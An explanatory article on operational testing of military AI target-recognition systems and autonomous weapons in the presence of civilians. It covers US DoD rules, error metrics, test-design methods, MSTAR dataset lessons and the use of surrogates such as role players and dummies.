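# Operational testing of military AI around civilians: how trials are built, what they can show, and when they mislead

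## What operational testing is and what it measures

In operational testing, the intended users of a military system try it in conditions like those it will be used in, to see whether it works for the mission. Armed forces test rifles, radios and aircraft this way before relying on them. For systems that use artificial intelligence to find, classify or attack targets, those conditions include civilians and the cars, farm tools, market stalls and washing lines around them. Testers use the word "clutter" for anything in a scene, other than a target, that can hide a target or be mistaken for one. Civilians and clutter are hard to put on a test range, and doing so is dangerous when the weapon is live.

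In an imaginary trial, an army tests a small drone it has bought, whose software picks out armed fighters in video and draws a box around each one on the operator's screen. The testers fill a mock town of forty buildings on a training ground with role players, who are paid or ordered to take part. A few play fighters and carry dummy rifles. Most play residents, who shop, carry tools, ride motorbikes and stand in doorways. For a week, a platoon that had no part in developing the drone flies it over the town and searches for the fighters. Every role player wears a tracker, so the testers have their own record of who was where at each moment. They score the software's boxes against this record, which is called the ground truth.

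By then the drone has been through developmental testing, in which engineers check a system against its specification. They check whether the camera can resolve a rifle at 400 metres, whether the battery lasts forty minutes, and whether the software finds nine in ten of the fighters in a stored set of images. A drone can pass all of these tests and still do badly over the town, because the platoon flies it higher than the engineers assumed, or because the light is fading and the operator is watching three boxes on the screen while listening to the radio.

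The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the general rulebook for operational testing, requires agencies to test the version of a system that troops will receive, with trained operators, in "operationally relevant and representative conditions". Testers judge four things: effectiveness (whether a unit can do its mission with the system), suitability (whether the unit can use it and keep it running in the field), survivability and, for weapons, lethality. Harm to civilians is not a separate category, so a tester who wants to measure it has to include it under one of the four, most naturally effectiveness.

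The two stages overlap more than the definitions suggest. The instruction directs test agencies to use as much developmental data as they can, which saves money and range time. It also requires a formal process for deciding whether the data are good enough, including a review of earlier results that later hardware or software changes may have undermined. This review matters a great deal for AI, because if the developer retrains the drone's recognition model halfway through the week, the results from Monday and Tuesday come from a model that will no longer be used.

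### The system under test

Testers judge the whole system, which includes the model, the sensors and data feeds, the interface and, where relevant, the operator. A model that did well on a developer's servers may do worse on a drone, since engineers often have to shrink it to fit a small onboard processor. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which adapts the general testing rules to AI, requires testers to consider the effects of this compression. They must also evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, and whether users notice and react when it does something unexpected.

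The consequences of a wrong label differ among three kinds of system. Target-recognition software, such as the drone's, labels what a sensor picks up and leaves the rest to people, so an operator may still catch a wrong box on the screen. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it, so a wrong label can lead to a strike without anyone checking it first. A decision-support tool combines drone video, intercepted calls, location records and old reports, and proposes people or buildings as targets to headquarters staff. Its mistakes put wrong entries on the list of proposed targets. The mock town is poorly suited to finding these mistakes, because a week of acting does not produce the months of records the tool uses.

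### Counting right and wrong labels

Suppose the week in the town yields 500 sightings, 50 of fighters and 450 of civilians. A sighting is one role player passing through the drone's view on one flight. The figures are invented, but the measures are standard.

| Ground truth | Software labels as target | Software does not label as target | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighter | 45 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 50 |
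| Civilian | 9 (false positives) | 441 (true negatives) | 450 |
| Total | 54 | 446 | 500 |

Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of its target labels that are correct, here 45 of 54, or 83%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it labels as targets, here 9 of 450, or 2%. Each of the nine false positives is a civilian misidentification, an event in which the system, or the operator using it, labels a civilian or a civilian object as a target.

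Precision and the false-positive rate measure the same nine mistakes against different totals. Precision matters to an officer deciding how far to trust a box on the screen, while the false-positive rate is closer to what a resident would want to know, the chance of being marked with one. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of people in the scene who are targets, so it can fall sharply in a town with fewer fighters even if the software performs as well as before.

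None of these figures means much alone. Recognition software usually gives each person a score and draws a box around anyone whose score passes a threshold, which the developer can change. With a lower threshold, the drone might find 49 of the 50 fighters but also box 30 civilians. Recall would rise to 98%, while the false-positive rate would more than triple, to 6.7%. If a report gave only the recall, this change would look like an improvement.

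Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is the least useful of these measures. In the table it is 486 of 500, or 97.2%. Software that never labelled anyone a fighter would still score 90%, because most people in the town are civilians. Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally. A drone that missed 14 fighters and boxed no civilians would score the same 97.2% as one that found every fighter and boxed 14 civilians.

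The manual requires a test strategy to include "model metrics such as accuracy, precision, and recall". Its glossary defines those three but not the false-positive rate, which here is the share of civilians the software misidentifies as fighters. Test planners could add that rate, since the strategy must also explain how they will derive further metrics for the system being tested, but a programme could comply with the manual's wording without reporting it.

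Some dangers to civilians do not show up in the table. If a weapon strikes a fighter the software labelled correctly and the blast kills the family next door, the strike still counts as a true positive. A child the software failed to detect counts as a true negative, the same as a child it detected and cleared. Such a miss may be harmless in a search drone, but it is a serious fault in a tool that a staff uses to judge whether the area around a target is empty.

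### What the American rules require

The most detailed public rules on this are American. The oldest is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012. The department is now also called the Department of War (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive's current public version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to go through developmental and operational testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that they will work as expected in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

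That wording differs from the 2012 version in two ways. The Department of Defense originally required measures that would "ensure" proper functioning, and it mentioned adaptive adversaries without the phrase about countermeasures. Scharre (2023), annotating the new text for the think tank CNAS, called "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". It is, but it is also closer to what testing can deliver, since no number of flights over a mock town can guarantee how a system will perform over a different town. The directive does not define "sufficient" numerically. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it ties the standard of testing to how bad an unintended engagement would be.

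The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The definition includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", so it covers harm to bystanders as well as to people misidentified as targets, and is broader than any measure in the table of counts. The aim is to reduce such events to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, which the directive explicitly distinguishes from "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Someone therefore has to decide how many misidentified civilians are acceptable for a given gain in recall, and the public text does not settle that question.

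Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need. At the first review, the officials must verify that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for "risks to non-targets". At the second, they must verify that testing has assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions. A substantial change to the algorithms, the target set or the intended environment can require new approvals, so a weapon approved for open desert would probably need another review before use in a city.

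The directive covers less than its reputation suggests. It applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The distinction is fine: a munition sent against one particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous, while one sent to find any tank of a given model is autonomous because it selects its own target. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. It therefore excludes the search drone over the mock town, if the drone carries no munition. It also excludes a decision-support tool that proposes targets to a staff, even if every proposal ends in an air strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s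 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update.

The wording of the directive quoted here dates from January 2023 and may change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and, as CSIS notes, to review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. A new version could tighten or loosen any of the text.

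The directive sets goals for testing, and Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, sets out the procedure for AI. The manual's most useful provision distinguishes four datasets. Developers train the model on a training set and tune it on a validation set. Developers and testers share a test set, so that both evaluate the finished model in the same way. The fourth, the independent test dataset, must have no item in common with the other three, and the testers may not show it to the developers.

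The test data are kept secret because developers who had the footage from the mock town could adjust the drone's software, perhaps without intending to, until it did well on those streets and those forty buildings. The score would then no longer measure how well it does anywhere else. The independent set must also be "operationally representative". It has to include examples unlike those in the training data, so that testers can see how the model copes with change. It should grow over time and may contain synthetic data. Testers can also judge whether their data are sufficient by checking whether features occur together as they do in the field. For example, the data should include dusk and long-handled tools together as well as separately.

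The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI, including large language models. A decision-support tool that runs on a language model would therefore fall outside the manual because it is generative, and outside the directive because it is not a weapon. The department promises to update the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI "mature", but the Pentagon already wants to use generative AI. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused contract changes that removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

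The manual as issued never mentions civilians. Its explanation of system safety refers to "unnecessary harm to users, equipment, or other systems", and the risk assessments that determine how much testing a system gets cover risks to the user, the programme, the mission and the department's operations. The omission of civilians from the risk assessments matters more, because a danger left out of them gets no test flights. A conscientious tester can still find grounds in the manual for considering civilians. Testers must evaluate the consequences of potential system errors, and a dataset for use in towns is hardly representative if it leaves out the people who live there. They must also take account of the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which covers avoiding unintended consequences. However, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with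 department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

Related rules fill part of the gap. Where Directive 3000.09 applies, test plans under the manual must satisfy it, which brings in unintended engagements and so, indirectly, civilians. This helps with weapons but not with an unarmed drone or a targeting list. The policy paragraph on test conditions in Instruction 5000.98 calls for "contested, congested, and constrained" environments with the full range of threats and targets. It lists cyber attack, electronic warfare and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, but not bystanders. The instruction separately requires the full spectrum of "natural and man-made environments", which a tester could reasonably read as including an inhabited town, though the wording doesn't require that reading.

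### Why civilians are hard to test against

Even with better wording, rare errors would be hard to measure. The drone in the table boxed one civilian in fifty, an error rate that a week of flying easily reveals. A system fit for use near a market should err far less often. If it mislabelled one civilian in 10,000, the 450 civilian sightings would most likely contain no mistakes, and the testers could not tell it from a system that never errs or from one that errs several times as often.

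Testers can let the software draw a box around a role player, but they cannot let the worst error happen, which is a weapon firing at that person. A trial with people therefore stops at the label, or at a simulated shot, and testers have to study what follows with dummies, empty buildings or computer models. The Department of Defense manual requires test strategies to include modelling and simulation to cover "infrequent and dangerous conditions".

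Whether the software takes a man for a fighter also depends on his behaviour, including what he carries, how he moves and whom he stands beside. In war, all of these change when a drone appears overhead, as people run, freeze, crowd into a doorway or come out to film it. Role players know the drone is harmless, so they may not react as residents would. The directive requires testing against adversaries who adapt, and some of their adaptations, such as leaving off uniforms and moving among residents, make civilians look more like targets. But its section on testing has no similar requirement covering how the residents themselves react.

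Fixing one of these problems tends to worsen another. Testers can simulate the town a million times overnight without endangering anyone, but every simulated resident moves as a programmer decided they would. If the testers use real people instead, they get only a few dozen flights and have to remove the munition from the drone.

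## Choosing the test conditions: civilians and clutter as factors

In a few dozen flights, testers can try the drone in only a few dozen situations, so they have to choose them carefully. To turn a vague setting like "a town with civilians in it" into a list of trials, they describe the intended use, name the conditions that might change the result, pick a few values for each, and decide which combinations to stage. At this scale, a trial is a single staged scene, such as a boy walking past a doorway at dusk while the drone flies over.

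### From a town to a list of factors

The description of intended use should come from the unit that will fly the drone. Suppose the platoon expects to work at 100 to 300 metres, by day and night, over small towns that half the residents have left, against fighters in ordinary clothes. That description sets the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system should work. Testers design the trial from it, so they won't stage a weekly market if nobody mentions that these towns still hold one.

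Testers call a condition that may affect the result a factor, and the values they give it levels. A list for the mock town might start like this:

| Factor | Possible levels | Why it might matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density of civilians | empty street, a few people, market, dense crowd | People overlap in the image |
| Distance from nearest fighter | 2 m, 20 m, 100 m, no fighter in view | The software may treat company as evidence |
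| Age | child, teenager, adult, elderly person | Training images may include few children |
| Dress | work clothes, long robe, school uniform, army-surplus jacket | Some civilians wear military clothing |
| Object carried | nothing, pipe, shopping bag, phone | A pipe can look like a rifle |
| Vehicle | none, motorbike, car, pickup truck | Fighters use the same vehicles |
| Movement | standing, walking, running, crouching | Frightened people take cover too |
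| Protected building nearby | none, school, clinic, place of worship | It changes who is in the street and how bad an error would be |
| Light | midday, low sun, dusk, night | Colour and outline fade |
| Weather | clear, haze, rain, dust | Contrast drops |
| Camera angle | overhead, steep, medium, shallow | From overhead, a person is mostly head and shoulders |
| Damage to buildings | none, broken windows, fallen walls, rubble | Rubble breaks up outlines and casts odd shadows |

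The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) has a similar list, with weather and terrain at the top. Unlike the department's manual on AI testing, it mentions people who are not fighting, listing pedestrians and bystanders with wildlife under "background and clutter". A tester who follows the guidebook will therefore include some civilians in the plan, but probably as one factor, "bystanders present or absent", rather than the eight in the table.

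Twelve factors with four levels each give 16,777,216 combinations. Staging them all would take about 320 years at ten minutes per trial, around the clock. The guidebook puts the number of combinations for a real autonomous system in the billions to trillions.

Choosing levels is difficult. Light fades continuously, but a test plan needs a small number of named conditions, so someone has to decide where "dusk" starts and stops. If the drone's camera fails only in the last ten minutes before dark, a trial at sunset will count as dusk but miss the failure. Narrower levels would catch it, but they increase the number of combinations to test. The guidebook lists levels that are too coarse or too fine among the things that make coverage harder to achieve, and no general rule exists for choosing the right ones.

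Testers can also control some factors better than others. They can schedule light and hand out pipes, but they can't control the weather, so they record it and hope for variety. They can't move damaged buildings either. If the platoon flies over the intact streets on Monday and the ruined ones on Friday, any difference in results may come from the rubble or from the practice gained during the week. Running the trials in random order deals with this problem when the factors are easy to change. When they aren't, the platoon should at least visit both parts of town on several days.

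### Sixteen trials out of 1,024

Five of the factors are age, light, object carried, movement and distance from the nearest fighter. If each has four levels, they give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. If the testers could run only sixteen of these, they would leave 1,008 untested.

Changing one factor at a time from an easy baseline never tests two difficulties together, though the plan is intuitive and easy to explain. The baseline might be an adult standing empty-handed at midday with no fighter in view. Each of the five factors has three other levels, so the baseline and fifteen variations use all sixteen trials. The five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has sixteen combinations of levels, which makes 160 combinations in all. The plan covers only 70 of them and tests each non-baseline level once.

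A designed experiment changes several factors at once, in a pattern that still lets the testers separate their effects. Sixteen trials can be arranged like this:

| Trial | Age | Light | Carrying | Movement | Nearest fighter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | child | midday | nothing | standing | 2 m |
| 2 | teenager | midday | pipe | walking | 20 m |
| 3 | adult | midday | bag | running | 100 m |
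| 4 | elderly | midday | phone | crouching | none |
| 5 | child | low sun | pipe | running | none |
| 6 | teenager | low sun | nothing | crouching | 100 m |
| 7 | adult | low sun | phone | standing | 20 m |
| 8 | elderly | low sun | bag | walking | 2 m |
| 9 | child | dusk | bag | crouching | 20 m |
| 10 | teenager | dusk | phone | running | 2 m |
| 11 | adult | dusk | nothing | walking | none |
| 12 | elderly | dusk | pipe | standing | 100 m |
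| 13 | child | night | phone | walking | 100 m |
| 14 | teenager | night | bag | standing | none |
| 15 | adult | night | pipe | crouching | 2 m |
| 16 | elderly | night | nothing | running | 20 m |

Any two levels from different columns appear together in exactly one trial. The four dusk trials and the four midday trials each include every age, object, kind of movement and distance, so the testers can compare dusk with midday fairly, using four results for each.

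This pattern cannot measure how factors act together. Sixteen results allow fifteen independent comparisons, and estimating the separate effects of five factors with four levels each uses all fifteen. If the software handles children well and dusk well but does badly with children at dusk, that failure will appear in the analysis as an effect of the object, the movement or the distance.

Combinatorial testing uses the same kind of table for a different purpose. Its users, who come mostly from software engineering, care less about estimating the effect of dusk than about making sure that every combination of a given size occurs at least once, in case it triggers a failure. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the coverage of a dataset $D$ for combinations of $t$ levels as

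$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|}$$

where $D^t$ is the set of such combinations that occur in the data and $\mathcal{U}^t$ is the set of all valid ones. "Valid" excludes the impossible, such as a toddler driving a pickup truck.

The sixteen trials cover all 160 possible pairs of settings, but only a quarter of the possible combinations of three. There are ten ways to choose three of the five factors, and each choice has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, for a total of 640. Each trial contains ten of these, and in this design no two trials share one, so the sixteen trials cover 160.

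Testing every pair of levels takes relatively few trials even as the list of factors grows, which explains much of the method's appeal. For the twelve-factor list, 64 trials are enough to cover all 1,056 pairs. Larger combinations require many more trials. Even for the five factors alone, covering every combination of three levels takes at least 64 trials, and covering every combination of four takes 256.

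### A child, at dusk, carrying a pipe

Now suppose the software has one serious fault. It labels a child carrying a pipe at dusk as a fighter, every time, and makes no other mistakes. (How testers get a child, or something that passes for one, onto a range is a separate problem.)

Of the sixteen trials, trial 9 has a child holding a bag at dusk, trial 5 has a child carrying a pipe in low sun, and trial 12 has an elderly person carrying a pipe at dusk. The software passes all three. The testers can truthfully report that they covered children at dusk, children with pipes, and pipes at dusk, and that the drone misidentified nobody. If they had assigned the levels to the pattern at random, they would have had a one-in-four chance of including the fatal combination, a child carrying a pipe at dusk.

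If the testers had been lucky, they would have seen one failure in sixteen, in a scene that also had a particular movement and distance. The obvious next step is to repeat that scene five times, changing one condition each time. If the box disappears when an adult replaces the child, when the sun is up, or when the hands are empty, but stays when the child walks instead of running, the testers have found the cause. A test plan should keep some flights in reserve for these repeats, because a team that has committed every flight before testing begins can't explain a failure like this one even if it finds it.

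It is also hard to estimate from the score how common the fault is. The dangerous combination makes up one in 64 possible scenes, about 1.6%, but the sixteen trials would show a failure rate of either zero or 6.25%. The commander cannot use either figure to predict how often the fault will occur in a real town, because that depends on how many children there carry pipes at dusk.

One response is to run more trials. With 64, the testers could include every combination of three conditions, but they could instead use those flights to repeat the sixteen scenes four times each and find faults that occur only sometimes. Another response is to add suspicious scenes by hand. Anyone who has watched drone video of a town under repair could guess that a pipe in poor light is worth a trial, and the testers can add it as a seventeenth scene. The Department of Defense recommends a third approach in its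 autonomy guidebook, which is to run large batches of cheap tests first, often in simulation, then use the expensive live trials where the outcome is in doubt, because scenes that the software will obviously pass or fail yield little evidence. This works well if the cheap tests include children with pipes, but if they don't, the live trials probably won't either.

The case for covering small combinations depends on most faults needing only one or two conditions to appear. That is often a reasonable assumption for ordinary software, where a fault usually sits in a branch of code that a few settings switch on. A recognition model has no such branches and responds to the whole image, so a fault may depend on the angle of the pipe and the colour of the wall behind it, neither of which is in the table. Covering every pair is a sensible minimum for a trial around civilians, but it doesn't show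 that the remaining 1,008 combinations are safe.

### What the MSTAR programme learned about conditions

Researchers working on radar vehicle recognition have been arguing about test conditions since the 1990s, when the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the US Air Force's research laboratory ran the MSTAR programme (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). It used synthetic aperture radar, in which a moving aircraft builds an image of the ground from many echoes. The public dataset shows ten types of vehicle, mostly tanks and armoured carriers but also a truck and a bulldozer, from every side.

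The programme's lasting contribution to testing is the distinction between standard and extended operating conditions. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) describes standard conditions as those in which the test vehicles have the same serial numbers and configurations as the vehicles in the training images, and only the viewing angles differ. Researchers commonly train on images taken from about 17 degrees above the horizontal and test on images from about 15. Under extended conditions, the test images differ much more from the training images. A turret may have turned, the vehicle may be another version of the same model, or the radar may view it from a much steeper angle. One extended test in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) uses training images from 17 degrees and test images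 from as high as 45.

Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, gave an early account of why this matters. A system that matches sensor data against a library of measured examples can handle only the scenarios in that library. They favoured systems that predict how a target would look in a new situation. The neural networks that later took over the field also learn from examples, so the warning applies to them too. Ross and Mossing (1999) also stressed independent evaluation and "extensibility", which is roughly how well a system performs outside the conditions it was built for.

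The most telling drop in performance came from changing the background. Networks often score above 95% on MSTAR, according to *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (Milligan, 2026). *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the clutter in the test images with different clutter, and accuracy fell to 50–60%. In another experiment it describes, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the clutter alone, without the vehicles, and it still identified the right vehicle more than 40% of the time. Guessing among the ten types would score about 10%. Most of this work used small networks and single runs, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even so, a network that can identify vehicles from clutter alone has learned patterns in the dataset that will be useless elsewhere.

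*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) states that the usual test hid the problem because its images had the same backgrounds as the training images. A mock town can hide the same kind of fault. If the role players who act as fighters always stand in the open while the residents stay in doorways, testers can't tell software that recognises fighters from software that recognises people in the open. Testers therefore have to treat background as a factor like any other and have the fighters and residents swap places.

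MSTAR is also limited as a test of the risk to civilians. Each image contains exactly one labelled vehicle, close to the centre, with little around it. In the standard test, a network only has to choose which of ten vehicles is shown, and never has to decide whether there is a target at all. It can therefore get a nearly perfect score without being tested on whether it would mistake a tractor for a tank.

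The distinction between standard and extended conditions has also become less clear with use. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, found that researchers had created so many versions of both that their results were hard to compare. The dataset introduced in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) should help. It covers 40 vehicle types in varied, realistic scenes and is intended to replace MSTAR. The paper also compared 15 recognition methods under seven experimental settings. Researchers have since begun looking for background shortcuts in the new data too.

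### Comparing the test with the town

Testers would like a numerical measure of how well a set of trials matches the place where the drone will fly. The Department of Defense asks for criteria of this kind in Manual 5000.101 and gives two examples: how far the test data differ from the training data, and whether the combinations of features found in the operating environment also appear in the test. The manual does not set a pass mark for either.

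The second comparison follows directly from counting combinations. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* gives a formula for it, called set difference combinatorial coverage:

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

where $A \cap B$ holds the combinations found in both. In words, it is the share of the combinations in $A$ that are missing from $B$. Despite the name, a low score is good. Suppose analysts go through a month of surveillance video from the region, note the same five factors for each person, and find 120 of the 160 possible pairs. If the developer's training images contain 90 of those, the score is 30/120, or 25%. For the sixteen trials in the mock town it is zero, because they contain every pair. But if the same video shows 400 different combinations of three, the trials can include at most 160 of them, so the score is at least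 60%.

The comparison with training data helps testers decide where to fly. The manual requires programme managers to give them access to that data, so they could begin with the 30 pairs absent from it. Some evidence supports starting there. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes CODEX, a tool for measuring coverage that grew out of work for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to drone video. Models performed more erratically on test images containing combinations absent from their training data than on images whose combinations were in it. Erratic performance can include good results, so a single pass on an unfamiliar combination proves little.

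The centre acknowledges that the method is harder to apply to recognition models than to ordinary software, because testers need an image containing each combination and can't simply write down the inputs. It is also unclear where to draw the lines between levels, or how many examples of a combination a model needs before it performs as well on it as on the others. Basic coverage counts a combination as present whether it occurs once or ten thousand times. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes a check of whether situations in a dataset occur, and occur together, about as often as they do in the field. Testers may deliberately include more of the rare cases in a trial, as long as they reweight the results before applying them to combat.

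A more basic weakness of all these counts is that they include only factors that someone thought to name. The sixteen trials cover 100% of pairs, but only those from five columns. If the town's water supply has failed and residents are carrying jerrycans on their shoulders, the score does not change, because no column has a level for jerrycans. Adding one would lower the score, even though the trials would be the same. A programme can therefore get a high score by keeping its list of factors and levels short.

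Some measures don't require testers to name factors. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reviews one such measure, "surprise adequacy", which scores how unusual a network's internal response to a test image is compared with its responses to the training images. The department's AI guidebook suggests comparing synthetic images with real ones using principal components analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary. Testers could also use it to compare video from the mock town with video from a real one. If the two sets vary in very different ways, something is missing from the mock town.

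These methods can detect a difference that nobody had listed, but they don't identify it or show whether it affects the software. They also need real video of the place, and an army preparing for a war somewhere new may have none. According to the guidebook, developers and operators usually don't know in advance which relationships in the data a model will rely on.

An easy precaution is to leave a few flights unscripted. The role players go about the town as they like for an afternoon, and afterwards the testers look at every civilian the software drew a box around and try to work out why. If one of them was beating a carpet with a stick, the testers add "carpet beater" to the list of objects.

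## Civilians on the range: role players, dummies and real towns

In the fifth of the sixteen trials, a child has to run through the mock town in low sun, carrying a pipe. The testers could use a real child, if a parent and an ethics committee agreed. They could also use a short adult, whose head is proportionally smaller and who runs differently, or a child-sized dummy, which doesn't run. Testers call any stand-in for a real civilian a surrogate.

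Surrogates vary in realism and price, and so do the places where testers can use them:

| Method | What it reproduces | What it leaves out | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role players | Human movement, clothing, body heat, some improvisation | Real fear, most children and frail people | Wages, supervision, ethical review, no live fire |
| Static dummies | Size, outline, clothing | Movement and warmth | Little, and testers can shoot at them |
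| Heated dummies | The above, plus a warm shape on a thermal camera | Movement, the uneven heat of a real body | Power, preparation, repairs |
| Moving robotic targets | A person's path and speed | Gait, gestures, most postures | More per target, and smooth ground |
| Mock towns | Corners, stairs, doorways, shadows | The belongings and phone traffic of people who live there | Construction, then competition for dates |
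| Real towns, sensing only | Actual residents and their clutter | Fighters, war, the testers' control over events | Permissions, privacy safeguards, missing ground truth |

### Dummies and moving targets

To test an armed drone, testers first fly it unarmed over people and record whom it would have attacked. They then arm it and let it fire at dummies on an empty range. The firing shows whether the munition hits what the software chose, but it shows little about whether the software would choose a frightened resident, because dummies don't behave like frightened people.

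A weapon that picks its own targets is hard to test safely even on an empty range. Range staff can work out where an ordinary rocket might land and clear that area. With an autonomous weapon, they also have to consider everything it could reach and mistake for a target, including their own trucks. Conrad Grant, chief engineer of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, asked how ranges could stay safe during such tests at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Key Challenges for Effective Testing and Evaluation Across Department of Defense Ranges* (2021). Clearing a larger area is difficult. The Pentagon's acting head of operational testing told the same workshop that the ranges can't expand because of surrounding development and ecological concerns.

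For some purposes a dummy is better than an actor, because it can hold a pipe at exactly the same angle for forty passes. But an unheated dummy may barely show on a thermal camera, and a heating element only partly solves this. A person's bare face is usually warmer than the outside of their jacket, so an evenly heated dummy looks different from a person.

The equipment that moves a dummy can also affect the test. When the US road-safety regulator tested cars that brake for pedestrians, it moved some mannequins on a pole under an overhead gantry and others on a platform dragged across the road. It then decided to switch to ground-based propulsion because of concerns about the pole. Military testers have reason to worry about such equipment too, because if a sensor can detect the pole or the wheels, the software may be reacting to those rather than to the dummy.

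Dummies and live actors should each play both fighters and residents, for the same reason that fighters and residents have to swap places in the town. Otherwise software could get a perfect score just by telling dummies from actors.

### The Army's pedestrian experiments

The US Army Research Laboratory used both dummies and people in experiments on whether driverless vehicles could operate safely near pedestrians. In one, the laboratory and General Dynamics Robotic Systems drove an experimental vehicle past standing and moving mannequins, moving vehicles, and clutter such as barrels, fire hydrants and traffic cones. They compared seven detection algorithms. The three that showed promise detected the mannequins and vehicles with probabilities of 0.64 to 0.85 and had misclassification probabilities of 0.14 to 0.37. These three detected moving mannequins slightly more often than fixed ones.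 At 20 kilometres per hour, the minimum detection distance of 19.38 metres would have given the vehicle at least 3.5 seconds to avoid a detected object.

In September 2007, people walked in front of the moving vehicle for the first time in the programme. The laboratory and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested eight algorithms while varying the vehicle's speed, the pedestrians' speed and the amount of clutter. The pedestrians followed fixed routes on which they approached the vehicle, moved away from it, crossed close to one another and passed briefly out of sight.

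NIST used radio tags that could locate people and objects to about 20 centimetres on sites as large as 400 by 200 metres. That is accurate enough to tell which of two people in a doorway the software has drawn a box around, which an ordinary phone's satellite positioning often can't do. *Performance Measurements for Evaluating Static and Dynamic Multiple Human Detection and Tracking* (Bodt, Camden and colleagues, 2010) also describes a live display that let the team catch data collection errors early. Without one, testers may not notice for days that a tracker has stopped working.

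The last of the five studies tested six algorithms on NIST's campus in Maryland in 2009. Bodt and Camden (2010), in *A final evaluation of pedestrian detection and tracking from a moving platform*, explain that the team choreographed the walkers so that the sensors saw them from a similar angle regardless of speed and clutter. This made comparisons fair but the pedestrians unusually orderly. In the main study everyone walked upright. Groups, curved paths, hidden paths and other postures appeared only in side tests, although people in a town under attack are likely to crouch and huddle.

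The algorithms also had an easier task than the drone's software, because a driverless vehicle should avoid everybody and doesn't need to distinguish fighters from civilians. The experiments are a good model for building ground truth and controlling conditions, but their detection rates don't measure how often software would mistake a resident for a target.

### Mock towns and the people in them

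The laboratory used a ready-made mock town for its next robotics programme. *Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance (RCTA) 2011 Baseline Assessment Experimental Strategy* (Bodt, 2011) describes the site, an Army training site in Pennsylvania with a police station, a hotel, a church and a cemetery. The other sites considered had too few structures or were hard to schedule or get approved. The team still had to abandon one test on arrival because the aerial photograph used for planning had not shown an important terrain feature.

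The plan listed people as obstacles, along with doorways, slopes, stairs, drop-offs and alleys. The robot had no software for recognising them yet, so analysts were to interpret its video and set a baseline for later systems. This was reasonable for a test of how well a robot gets around, but it also shows that a trial in a town with realistic buildings can test almost nothing involving residents.

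Mock towns reproduce corners and stairwells well, but radio signals and the mess inside and between houses less well. At the National Academies workshop, David Tremper, the Pentagon's director of electronic warfare, complained that electronic-warfare ranges tend to be in remote places with almost no other radio traffic. A mock town far from any real one has the same problem. This matters little when testing a drone that uses only a camera, but a realistic test of a targeting tool that combines video with intercepted calls would need thousands of residents' phones in the background.

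Testers hire people to populate the buildings. If the imaginary town has fifty residents, each working a forty-hour week at an assumed $30 an hour, their wages come to $60,000, or about $133 for each of the 450 civilian sightings. Supervisors, trackers, transport and the range cost extra.

The Army already employs civilian role players at its large training centres, such as Fort Irwin in California, where units practise operating around mock towns before they deploy. Testers might save a great deal by bringing their drone to these exercises. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) shows a brigade experimenting with a drone at Fort Irwin, and describes work to give small drones software that helps soldiers find targets.

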